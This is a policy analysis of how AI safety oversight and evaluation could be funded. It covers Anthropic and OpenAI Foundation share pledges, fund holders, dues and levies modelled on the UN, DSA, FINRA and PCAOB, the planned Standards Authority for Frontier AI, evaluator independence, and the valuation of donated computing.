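### Pledges of company shares

AI companies have made some of their largest promises for public purposes in shares. A share pledge raises three problems that a cash pledge doesn't: how much the shares are worth, when the holder can sell them, and who decides what to do with them.

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline at the time, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*.

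It is unclear whether the stockholders have approved the plan. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the fund "received" nearly 850 million shares. But three days after the listing, Pollard (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company "plans to dedicate" them. A ledger should show the shares as pledged until records confirm that the stockholders approved the plan and the shares were transferred.

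Their value changed by billions of dollars within two days. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives the first day's prices, and Zinner gives the second day's close. The last column shows what would have happened if Company C had pledged 100,000 such shares instead of $10 million.

| Moment | Price per share | 850 million shares | 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $71bn | $8.3m |
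| Opening on November 19 | $111.50 | $95bn | $11.2m |
| Close on November 19 | $97.17 | $83bn | $9.7m |
| Close on November 20 | $88.91 | $76bn | $8.9m |

The percentage is ambiguous too. The Paypers valued Anthropic at the close of its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion counting only the shares already issued, and at $1.8 trillion including those the company may still have to issue. Five per cent is $65 billion on the first figure and $90 billion on the second. A share pledge should therefore state a number of shares.

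Selling the fund's shares takes time. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in the listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The fund's stake would be almost as large, so selling it quickly would probably push the price down. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. It is not known whether the fund faces a similar restriction.

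Anthropic controls the fund through a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, an LLC doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, as an American private foundation must, and it has to disclose less. It can also make payments that a charity could not, such as direct payments to workers who have lost their jobs, which is an advantage for some of the fund's possible aims. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now".

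Outside shareholders could not force the fund to pay for anything. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and that a separate trust elects most of the board. If stockholder approval for the fund counts as a general matter and the vote takes place after the listing, the founders can grant it alone. The extra 2% steps would still depend on the board.

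The larger difficulty for joint oversight is the fund's purpose. Anthropic's announcement lists AI safety research among the activities that will stay inside the company because they also have commercial value. Its examples for the fund are donations to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers. At the November 20 price, about 0.4% of the pledged shares would endow the testing programme's core at a 5% return, but that does not give the programme any claim on the money.

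Gifts from employees may be a more likely source. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match donations that its employees had pledged by the end of September, and UA.News reports that much of the money will probably go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. An evaluator that accepts shares would own part of a company whose models it tests, so a damaging finding could reduce the value of its own savings. It should sell the shares as soon as it can. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, would have to decide whether gifts from their employees count as company money.

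The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a larger fortune that is harder to sell. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion, with no time frame, to causes such as health research and reducing the harm that AI may do. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion to such causes over the following year. At that pace, granting the full $25 billion would take 25 years.

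*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, the figure that OpenAI gave in October 2025. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. At that valuation, the 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, before allowing for the new investors' share. The stake is not cash, and OpenAI does not expect to list its shares before 2027, so until then the foundation has to find private buyers if it wants to sell.

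The OpenAI Foundation's record is short but includes one completed promise. In 2024 it granted only $7.6 million. It reports that it has since awarded all of its $50 million People-First AI Fund, ending with a $9.5 million round in 2026, and committed another $50 million. The $1 billion plan also includes "AI resilience", which covers the new problems that more capable AI will cause. Evaluation could fit under that heading, but a programme cannot include the money in its budget until the foundation signs an agreement that names the programme and a sum. Since the foundation appoints OpenAI's board, its money would raise the same doubts about independence as money from OpenAI.

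A programme that is offered shares should ask for a promise in dollars, with the shares as security. If Company C owes $10 million on January 1, it can deliver enough shares to raise that sum after selling costs, so C bears the risk of a fall in price. This matters most after a serious AI accident, when share prices may drop just as the programme has more to investigate.

### Who holds the money

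Contributors tend to choose an organisation to hold their money based on its reputation or low fees, and pay less attention to what happens to the money if that organisation closes. This matters even for a short programme, because the AI Safety Fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, closed within two years of the fund's launch.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness | If the holder closes |
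|---|---|---|---|
| Government department | It already has grant staff and legal powers | Ministers can change its priorities, and unspent money may lapse at the end of the year | Another department may take over, or the treasury may keep the balance |
| World Bank trust fund | Governments know the rules and trust the accounts | Setting it up is slow and costly for a small programme | Closure is unlikely, but the agreement should still name who gets the balance |
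| Charity | Its money has to serve its stated purposes | A small charity may have few staff and little cash of its own | The balance normally goes to similar purposes, if the charity has kept it separate |
| Industry body | It has close contact with companies and can collect their money quickly | Its members may build the models under test | Its own rules may decide, unless the contributors' agreement does |

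Keeping contributions separate from the holder's own money matters more than the holder's legal form. If the holder mixes them with its general funds and then fails, its creditors may have a claim on them. The World Bank pools IFFIm's cash with that of other funds but keeps the pool apart from its own money. Contributors should insist on a separate account and a right to move the balance, the grant contracts and the records to a named successor. Without the contracts and records, the successor might not know whom to pay.

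IFFIm, a British charity with its own board, goes further by separating ownership from management. It hires the World Bank to manage its money and relies on Gavi for administration. If either withdrew, IFFIm would still own the funds and could look for a replacement, though Gavi would be hard to replace because it is also IFFIm's only member. A joint AI programme could copy this on a small scale. A charity with a few unpaid trustees would own the money, and an experienced grantmaker would run the programme under a contract that the trustees could end.

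The charity's rules must allow it to accept money from every contributor. IFFIm is funded by government grants and cannot take donations from the public, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview INTERNATIONAL FINANCE FACILITY FOR IMMUNISATION COMPANY*. A programme backed by governments, companies and a foundation should check the rules before it asks anyone to sign.

A programme can also close with money left over and no agreed use for it. When COVAX, the scheme that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries, ended, Gavi had $480 million in unspent money from IFFIm. The donor governments, Gavi and IFFIm agreed to use it for vaccine manufacturing in Africa, outbreak response and other work. Five contributors that trust each other less could take years to agree, and by then the staff who know how to spend the money well might have left. The contribution agreement should therefore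 specify what leftover money may pay for.

Anthropic's fund would provide little money if the company failed. Creditors could probably claim the company's ownership of the LLC, and the shares inside would be worth little anyway. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate non-profit and could outlive OpenAI, but it might lose most of its wealth. A joint programme can therefore rely on contributions in shares only after someone has sold them and moved the cash to a holder that does not depend on the company.

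## Membership dues, levies and fees

A programme funded by pledges depends on each contributor's goodwill both to make the promise and to pay it. Some organisations avoid this by making contributions obligatory. States that join an international body usually owe an assessed contribution, calculated by a formula they have accepted. Companies may owe a levy, which the law requires of a whole class of them to fund their supervision. A private association can also charge its members dues, but these bind a company only while it chooses to belong. All three reduce the fundraising a programme has to do, but they differ considerably in what happens to a payer that stops paying.

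### How states share a bill

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, divides its budget among 25 member states in proportion to their net national income, averaged over several years. Germany, the largest economy among them, pays about a fifth. Because of the averaging, one unusually good or bad year hardly changes a country's bill, so finance ministries can plan more easily.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied on donors for its fuel bank, but it pays for most of its regular work, including its inspectors, from dues. It bases these dues on the United Nations scale of countries' capacity to pay. The UN takes a country's share of world income, reduces it for poor and heavily indebted countries, and applies a floor of 0.001% and a ceiling of 22%. The IAEA adjusts these shares because it has fewer members, and it charges poorer countries less for inspections. The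 United States pays about a quarter of the total.

The agency also has a voluntary fund for technical cooperation and suggests a share for each member. Anyone can see which countries gave less than their share. A joint AI programme whose members refuse binding dues could publish suggested shares in the same way.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is trying to rely more on members' dues and less on donations. Dues had fallen to roughly a sixth of its budget, and donors largely decided how it could spend the rest. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget, and in May 2025 they approved another increase of 20%. Governments that know the organisation well evidently thought dues were worth the extra cost.

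### Dues that arrive late

The UN had a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues to its regular budget at the end of 2025, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Members had paid about 77% of the dues for that year. That share is not clearly better than the Pandemic Fund's, which received at least 65% of the money pledged to it. The United States owed most of the unpaid UN dues. In January 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned members that the UN could run out of cash by July.

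Congress has to appropriate money for American dues, just as it does for American pledges, and can leave either out of the budget. Unpaid UN dues stay in the accounts as a debt that a later government may settle, whereas the cancelled American pledges to the Green Climate Fund left no debt to collect.

The main penalty for not paying dues takes effect slowly. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly when its unpaid dues reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. The IAEA has a similar rule. A member can therefore pay nothing for almost two years and keep its vote. The Assembly can exempt a country that is unable to pay.

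Iran lost its vote in the UN General Assembly in January 2022 because American sanctions had made it hard to pay its dues. South Korea then paid $18 million of those dues from Iranian funds frozen in Korean banks, and Iran got its vote back. The penalty helped to produce a payment within weeks because the sum was small and Iran wanted to vote.

The threat of losing its vote did not get the United States to pay its dues to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. American law barred payments to UNESCO after it admitted Palestine in 2011. The United States, which had been paying about 22% of the budget, lost its vote in 2013 and left at the end of 2018. By the time it rejoined in 2023, it owed more than $600 million. Losing a vote is a weak threat to a government whose own law forbids it to pay, or which is thinking of leaving anyway.

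In practice, a member can also escape its debts by leaving. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to the WHO. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it allowed withdrawal only if the country gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the current fiscal year, but the WHO could not enforce this.

The UN's financial rules worsen the shortfall caused by unpaid dues. If the organisation spends less than its budget, it has to credit the difference to its members, even when it spent less only because some of them had not paid. Suppose an AI programme with the same rule assesses its members $40 million, receives $30 million and spends all of it. It would owe them a $10 million credit for money it had not received, and next year's bills for the same budget would fall to $30 million. A joint programme should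 return only money it has received and no longer needs.

### Fees that the law sets

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The fee applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the bill by the number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year. If *C* is the cost, *u* the company's users, *U* the users of all the companies together and *P* the company's profit, the basic fee is the smaller of

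*C* × *u*/*U* and 0.0005 × *P*.

In the first year, 2023, the total was about €45 million. Meta said its fee was €11 million. Its 2022 profit was $23.2 billion, which made its cap $11.6 million, or about €11 million at that year's exchange rate. So the cap, rather than Meta's number of users, probably determined its fee.

A company that makes a loss pays nothing, and the others make up the difference as far as their own caps allow. Meta complained about this, with some reason, and the problem would be worse in AI, where a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still spend more than it earns. Suppose a regulator needs $40 million from three developers with 50%, 30% and 20% of the users. If the first makes a loss, the second's share rises to $24 million, but with a cap of 0.05% of profit, it would owe the full amount only if it made at least $48 billion. A levy on AI developers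 should base its cap on something other than profit, such as revenue.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them because the Commission had used the wrong legal form. It had laid down its method for counting users in the fee decisions themselves instead of in a delegated act, a type of rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct this, and the companies were not refunded in the meantime. The Commission said it only needed to make a formal correction. Still, a legislature that wants a levy to survive a lawsuit should write the formula into the law, including the definition of each number in it.

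Two American bodies raise much larger sums. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that supervises more than 3,000 securities firms. Firms pay fees based on their revenue, registered staff and trading. FINRA must submit fee changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can suspend a firm about three weeks after sending it a notice of unpaid fees.

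The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. Most of that comes from listed companies, in proportion to their market value, rather than from the auditors it inspects. The smallest companies are exempt. An auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind with its fee, so even a company with no interest in the PCAOB's work has a strong reason to pay.

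| Payment | What a payer risks by not paying | When |
|---|---|---|
| UN or IAEA dues | Its vote | When it owes about two years' dues |
| Digital Services Act fee | Interest, and enforcement through national courts | Once the payment is overdue |
| FINRA fees | Its right to trade for the public | About three weeks after a notice |
| PCAOB fee | A clean audit opinion | At the next annual audit |

The strongest penalties take away something the payer needs for its business. For an AI developer, the equivalent rule would bar certification of its new model while its fee is overdue. The regulator would need a quick way to settle disputes over the amount, since an accounting error could otherwise delay a release.

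Companies' legal duty to pay protected the PCAOB from late payment, but Congress can still abolish the board and its fee. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The provision was removed in the Senate.

### AI laws that could charge developers

Few AI laws charge developers for oversight so far. The EU's AI Act has no supervisory fee for developers of general-purpose models. Illinois will require developers to be audited, but each will pay an auditor it chooses.

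New York comes closest to a levy. Its RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced AI models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's legal summary *United States*. It puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight. The department already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, and the amended act appears to let it charge the largest AI developers a proportionate share of the office's costs. Each developer's bill will depend on the exact terms, which are in the signed text, and on how many developers the law covers.

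Australia may be the next opportunity to introduce a fee. On November 10, 2026, its government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) and would propose a new regulator to enforce them. The thresholds, penalties and start date are still open, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). This is a good time to settle who pays, since companies are more likely to accept a fee that is part of the original terms than one added later.

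In the United States, Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal authority that would license AI companies and fund itself through charter fees. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. It does not define "AI company", so it is impossible to estimate how many would pay.

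### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, modelled on FINRA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026. The body would test the most advanced models before their release. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and a test could later become a condition for selling in the United States. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent, the laboratories to fund the body, and start-ups and academic systems to be exempt.

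Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered a similar regulator that month. A draft executive order then stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article relaying an American report.

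The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI probably does not exist yet. The firmest evidence for it is OpenAI's statement on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had also confirmed the work, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Nearly everything else comes from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, who said that the hoped-for launch was the end of 2026 or early 2027 and that the name was tentative. By early December none of the three companies appeared to have published a charter, a list of members or a schedule of fees. Until one of them does, a ledger should list the authority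 as "planned".

Who would pay is also unsettled. Hassabis wrote that the funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing. He was proposing a body with government backing, and the companies have since dropped the government's part. They may keep his funding plan, but nobody has announced a budget or how the cost would be divided.

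Membership looks voluntary. 李 writes that the working group had not settled the rules for joining and did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the plan sets out no enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA fails here because brokers have to pay FINRA to keep trading, while an AI company that left the authority could go on selling its models.

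Hassabis expects companies to want to take part anyway, arguing that being tested would mark a laboratory as one that matters, TechCentral reports. This may well persuade a company trying to enter the top group, but it is less convincing for one already secure in it, which would probably owe the most.

### Why voluntary dues are fragile

Suppose the authority needs $40 million a year and has three members, with 50%, 30% and 20% of their combined revenue. They agree to split a quarter of the budget equally and the rest by revenue. If *T* is the budget, *a* the part they split equally, *n* the number of members and *s* a member's share of the combined revenue, the member owes

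*a* × *T*/*n* + (1 − *a*) × *T* × *s*.

Each member owes $3.3 million from the equal part. The other $30 million divides into $15 million, $9 million and $6 million.

| Member | Share of revenue | Dues with three members | Dues if the largest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | $18.3m | $0 |
| Middle | 30% | $12.3m | $23m |
| Smallest | 20% | $9.3m | $17m |

If the largest member leaves, the other two split the equal part of the dues between them and pay the rest in the ratio of their revenues, 3 to 2. The middle member's annual bill rises by 86%, from $12.3 million to $23 million, and the smallest member's rises by 82%, although neither company has grown or asked for more work. If the middle member values membership at $20 million a year, it will leave too, and the smallest member will owe the whole $40 million.

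The authority could collapse in this way even if it was worth the money. Suppose the three members valued it at $25 million, $20 million and $15 million, or $60 million together. Each would be paying less than its own valuation, but the largest member would still have a reason to leave, because it could save $18.3 million and keep using standards that the others paid for. The theory of joint projects predicts the same kind of waiting and free riding.

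A member could benefit from this without leaving. The largest could threaten to leave unless the others halve its dues. The others would then have to find another $9.2 million between them, which is less than the $18.3 million they would need if it left. The largest member could use the same threat to ask for a weaker test or a longer deadline, and the records would show only that the members had reached a compromise.

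Better rules can reduce the danger:

- The members can fix each company's dues in advance and let the budget fall when one leaves. After the largest went, the other two would still pay $21.7 million, enough for a core of $15 million like the one in the earlier testing programme. If the middle member left as well, the remaining $9.3 million would not cover it.
- A year's notice, with dues payable until it ends, would bring in another $18.3 million from the departing company and give the authority time to make cuts.
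- Votes should not depend on dues. If the largest payer had 46% of the votes, it would need the support of only one other member to decide everything.

A promise to pay membership dues should be easier to enforce than a pledge, because the member gets something in return, such as tests or a place in the discussions. However, the member can still choose not to renew.

A cap on the largest share would be of limited help, because with three members at least one has to pay a third or more of the budget. A cap of 33⅓% would charge each of them $13.3 million, so the smallest would pay a third of the budget with a fifth of the revenue. Only more members can make the authority less dependent on each one, so Meta's absence matters even to people who think the other three are sincere.

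The members also need to define revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, but Google earns most of its money from advertising, and AI now helps to sell many of its other products. Counting all of Google's revenue would make it pay nearly all the dues, while counting only what it calls AI revenue would let it decide how much it pays. The computing power each company uses to train its largest models may be a fairer base because it is more closely related to the risk and to the cost of testing, but it is harder for outsiders to verify than audited revenue.

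### When the evaluator depends on the firm it tests

A standards body can survive a quarrel with one member, but an evaluator with a single large client may not. Suppose an evaluator earns and spends $500,000 a month, gets 60% of its income from one developer, and has $1.5 million in reserve. If the developer stops paying, the evaluator will lose $300,000 a month and run out of cash in five months. If the developer provided only 10% of its income, the reserve would last two and a half years.

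The developer could put pressure on the evaluator without making a threat, by questioning an invoice or claiming that a draft report does not yet meet the contract. The evaluator's managers, worried about payroll, might then reconsider whether to include a damaging paragraph. There appears to be no public case of an AI company doing this, though it would be hard to detect.

The best evidence that payment affects auditors' findings comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers also assigned the auditors at random,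 paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the effect of the central pool cannot be separated from the effects of the lottery and the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also more routine than judging whether a model might deceive its developers. That probably strengthens the case for a pool in AI, because an auditor can more easily favour a client when the findings depend on judgement.

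Six companies have signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. On December 3, 2026, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each developer therefore seems likely to choose and pay its own auditor and, with four weeks to do it, may well turn to a firm it already works with.

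| Who pays the evaluator | Who can put pressure on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer it tests | The developer, by paying late or choosing someone else next time | The evaluator may lose most of its income over one report |
| A pool of developers | The largest payer, by threatening to leave | With few members, each still pays a large share |
| Developers, through a fee set by law | The legislature, and the authority that spends the money | It takes a law to start it and another to correct it |
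| Donors, with no company money | The donors | Donations may fall, or come from people with shares in the companies |

METR and other evaluators that refuse company money avoid the most direct pressure, but they still need the companies' permission to test their models, and a developer can delay that access. Their independence is also less clear when companies fund the bodies that their staff advise. METR's Beth Barnes was on the working group's list of possible scientific advisers to the new authority. So was Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to the American government's testing centre. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. If Barnes accepted, METR would still take no company money, but its head would be advising a body that the companies would probably finance.

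When a developer has to pay an evaluator directly, the contract can remove most of the developer's power over the result. The developer would pay the whole fee into escrow before the work starts. The escrow holder would release the money on fixed dates, whether or not the developer liked the findings, and the evaluator would be free to publish the date of any late payment. The developer could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year unless a third party makes the choice.

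### The case against levies

Large payers may capture the body they fund. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times quotes his complaint that the dispute over guardrails is about "who writes them". Gomez competes with those laboratories and has an interest in weaker rules for his own company, but the danger he describes is real. Even in good faith, three companies that write the standards and pay the staff could end up requiring whatever they already do.

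*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) focuses more on the danger of political control, and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. A levy can somewhat reduce the dangers of both industry and political control. If the law fixes the rate, neither the companies nor a president can punish the oversight body by withholding its income. The law still has to specify who appoints the body's board.

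Rivals may also take the companies to court. When competitors jointly set conditions for selling a product, antitrust authorities tend to scrutinise them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggested that governments may have to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A levy avoids part of the problem because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

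The burden on small developers is easier to deal with. If a fourth member with 1% of the combined revenue joined the authority in the example, it would owe $2.5 million from the equal part and $300,000 from the rest, or 7% of the budget. The equal part makes sense for three very large companies, since testing a model costs about the same whoever built it, but it would keep small companies out. The EU and the PCAOB both exempt smaller payers, and Hassabis would do the same. With a simple exemption, however, a company that grows slightly past the threshold suddenly owes millions. Charging a percentage only on revenue above the threshold avoids this jump.

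Legislation is slow, which is the hardest objection to answer for anyone who needs money next year. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and set the first fees in November 2023. In the United States, several bills in Congress would require independent audits or tests before release, but none has become law, as Tam points out. A scandal can speed up legislation, as when Congress created the PCAOB less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. But a law written that quickly may well contain mistakes in the formula, and a programme would struggle to plan its payroll around an event it can't predict.

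Voluntary dues could fill the gap if companies sign for long enough. In the example, a three-year agreement with fixed dues would guarantee $120 million, as long as the members stayed solvent and kept to the contract. The agreement could also end the dues when a legal levy begins, so that no member pays twice. Without such a clause, early members would have a financial reason to oppose the levy, and other companies would have one more reason to wait for the law instead of joining.

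## Contributions of computing power, model access and staff

A programme can check its bank statement to see whether dues and levies have arrived. Many companies would rather give computing power, access to their models or their employees' time, which they already have. These in-kind contributions can be more useful than cash, which cannot buy access to a model that its developer hasn't released. But their dollar value depends on who calculates it, and a programme may be unable to use much of what it receives.

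A donor usually values computing at its list price, which can be far above what it costs the donor to provide. AIwire's *Nvidia Secures $6.3B CoreWeave Deal, Commits to Major UK AI Rollout* (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company, could not sell. Giving some of that capacity away would cost Nvidia little beyond what it already owed, though there is no sign that it has done so. Such a gift is still worth accepting, and its low cost only becomes a problem when contributors divide costs or votes and one of them wants $1 million of credits to count the same as $1 million of cash.

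Computing power also loses value over time, because credits expire and hardware ages. If a test takes 10 hours on a current chip and 25 on an older donated one, 100,000 hours on the older chip equal only 40,000 on the current one. A programme that receives machines instead of computing hours also has to pay for electricity, repairs and a secure room.

### Putting a price on credits

A simple valuation multiplies the hours of a stated chip that the programme can use by a stated date, *h*, by the price it would otherwise pay for an hour, *p*:

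value = *h* × *p*.

British charities already use a similar test. Their accounting rules require them to value a donated service at what they would pay on the open market for an alternative of equal benefit, whatever price the donor puts on it.

In the testing programme example, Company D gives $3 million of computing on top of its cash. Suppose this is 600,000 hours at D's list price of $5 an hour. The credits run from January 1 to October 31, with a limit of 60,000 hours a month. D opens the account four months late, on May 1, so the programme can use only 360,000 hours, or 60%. A rival cloud company would have charged the programme $3.50 an hour, and each hour costs D $2 to supply.

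| What the figure measures | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| D's headline | 600,000 hours at $5 | $3m |
| Usable hours at D's list price | 360,000 hours at $5 | $1.8m |
| Value to the programme | 360,000 hours at $3.50 | $1.26m |
| D's cost of supplying the usable hours | 360,000 hours at $2 | $0.72m |

The programme should record $1.26 million, which is 42% of the $3 million headline figure. With the $37 million in cash, its contributions for the year are worth at most $38.26 million, rather than $40 million.

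D's conversion rate is 60%, the share of promised hours it delivered. The difference between $5 and $3.50 affects the programme's budget, but a high list price isn't a broken promise. If D had opened the account on time and the programme had lacked engineers until May, D's conversion rate would have been 100%. The value to the programme would still have been $1.26 million, but the shortfall would have been the programme's own fault.

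Even $1.26 million may be too high. If the programme had planned to buy only 200,000 hours, the credits save it $700,000. The other 160,000 hours may allow useful extra tests, but they do not free any money for salaries.

### Nvidia's $250 million and a British biosecurity laboratory

On October 14, 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing over five years for AI safety research in Britain, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia's press release promises $50 million of computing access a year for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for British researchers in general, and a smaller, unspecified share will go to BOLD, a laboratory led by Oxford; SOFAIR, led by University College London; and Imperial College London. The release does not name the AI Security Institute as a recipient, though the institute might qualify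 as part of the wider research community.

Nvidia will pay British cloud companies to provide the access, but it has not yet agreed on the providers, technical design or commercial terms. The release gives no start date, so the computing cannot be called late. Eight days after the announcement, Carrillo (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit. There appears to be no public report of a researcher using the computing yet, which is not surprising for a gift announced in October.

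The missing terms could change the size of the gift considerably. At $5 per chip per hour, $50 million would keep about 1,140 chips running all year, compared with about 1,630 at $3.50. Nvidia has also not defined delivery. It could count the money as delivered once it has paid a cloud company, even if researchers then wait six months for accounts. A ledger should count only the hours that researchers can use, and should record the chip and the hourly price.

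Ten days later the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the total as up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing credits, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash, so two-thirds of the announced total cannot be used to pay salaries.

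Anthropic's pledge of "up to" £100 million sets no minimum, so the company could provide £10 million and still meet it. Google DeepMind's pledge is vaguer, because the company only "will look to provide" access to its models. The announcement does not give delivery dates or explain how the companies arrived at £100 million each. It also combines credits, which have a price, with access and support, which may not. As with the Alignment Project's £27 million, readers cannot tell how much of the total is credits.

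### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

The best-known dispute over promised computing power took place inside OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to dedicate to this effort, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

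Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI gave its main reply that summer, after US senators asked about the promise. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one particular team.

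Kwon's reading is possible but not the natural one, because OpenAI had announced the new team and the computing power in the same sentence. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much computing power its safety work used, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept even the broader promise.

The team itself could not have calculated a conversion rate because, according to Fortune, nobody told it whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year or small amounts followed by most of the computing in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and owed the team 20 of them over four years. At an even pace, the team should have received about 4.2 units after ten months, but if most of the computing was due in the fourth year, it might have been owed almost nothing by then. The promise also shrank relative to OpenAI's total computing. If that total grew tenfold, 20%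 of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of it.

A programme can't plan tests around a pledged percentage of a company's computing power, so an agreement should convert the percentage into hours on a stated type of chip for each quarter.

### An annual review

The European Commission's RAISE initiative collects in-kind pledges for scientists who want to use AI, so it supports research rather than oversight. The Commission launched it at a summit in Dublin with initial pledges from Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Sanofi, Elsevier, Frontiers and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. According to The Brussels Times, donors can give model access, computing, software licences, data or training, and must show sustained support beyond their direct commercial interests.

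The Commission plans to review the pledges every year and present the progress at later summits. A joint AI safety programme could easily do the same. A fixed date gives a company's staff a reason to open the accounts before their chief executive appears at the summit, and it spares the programme the awkwardness of singling out one late donor.

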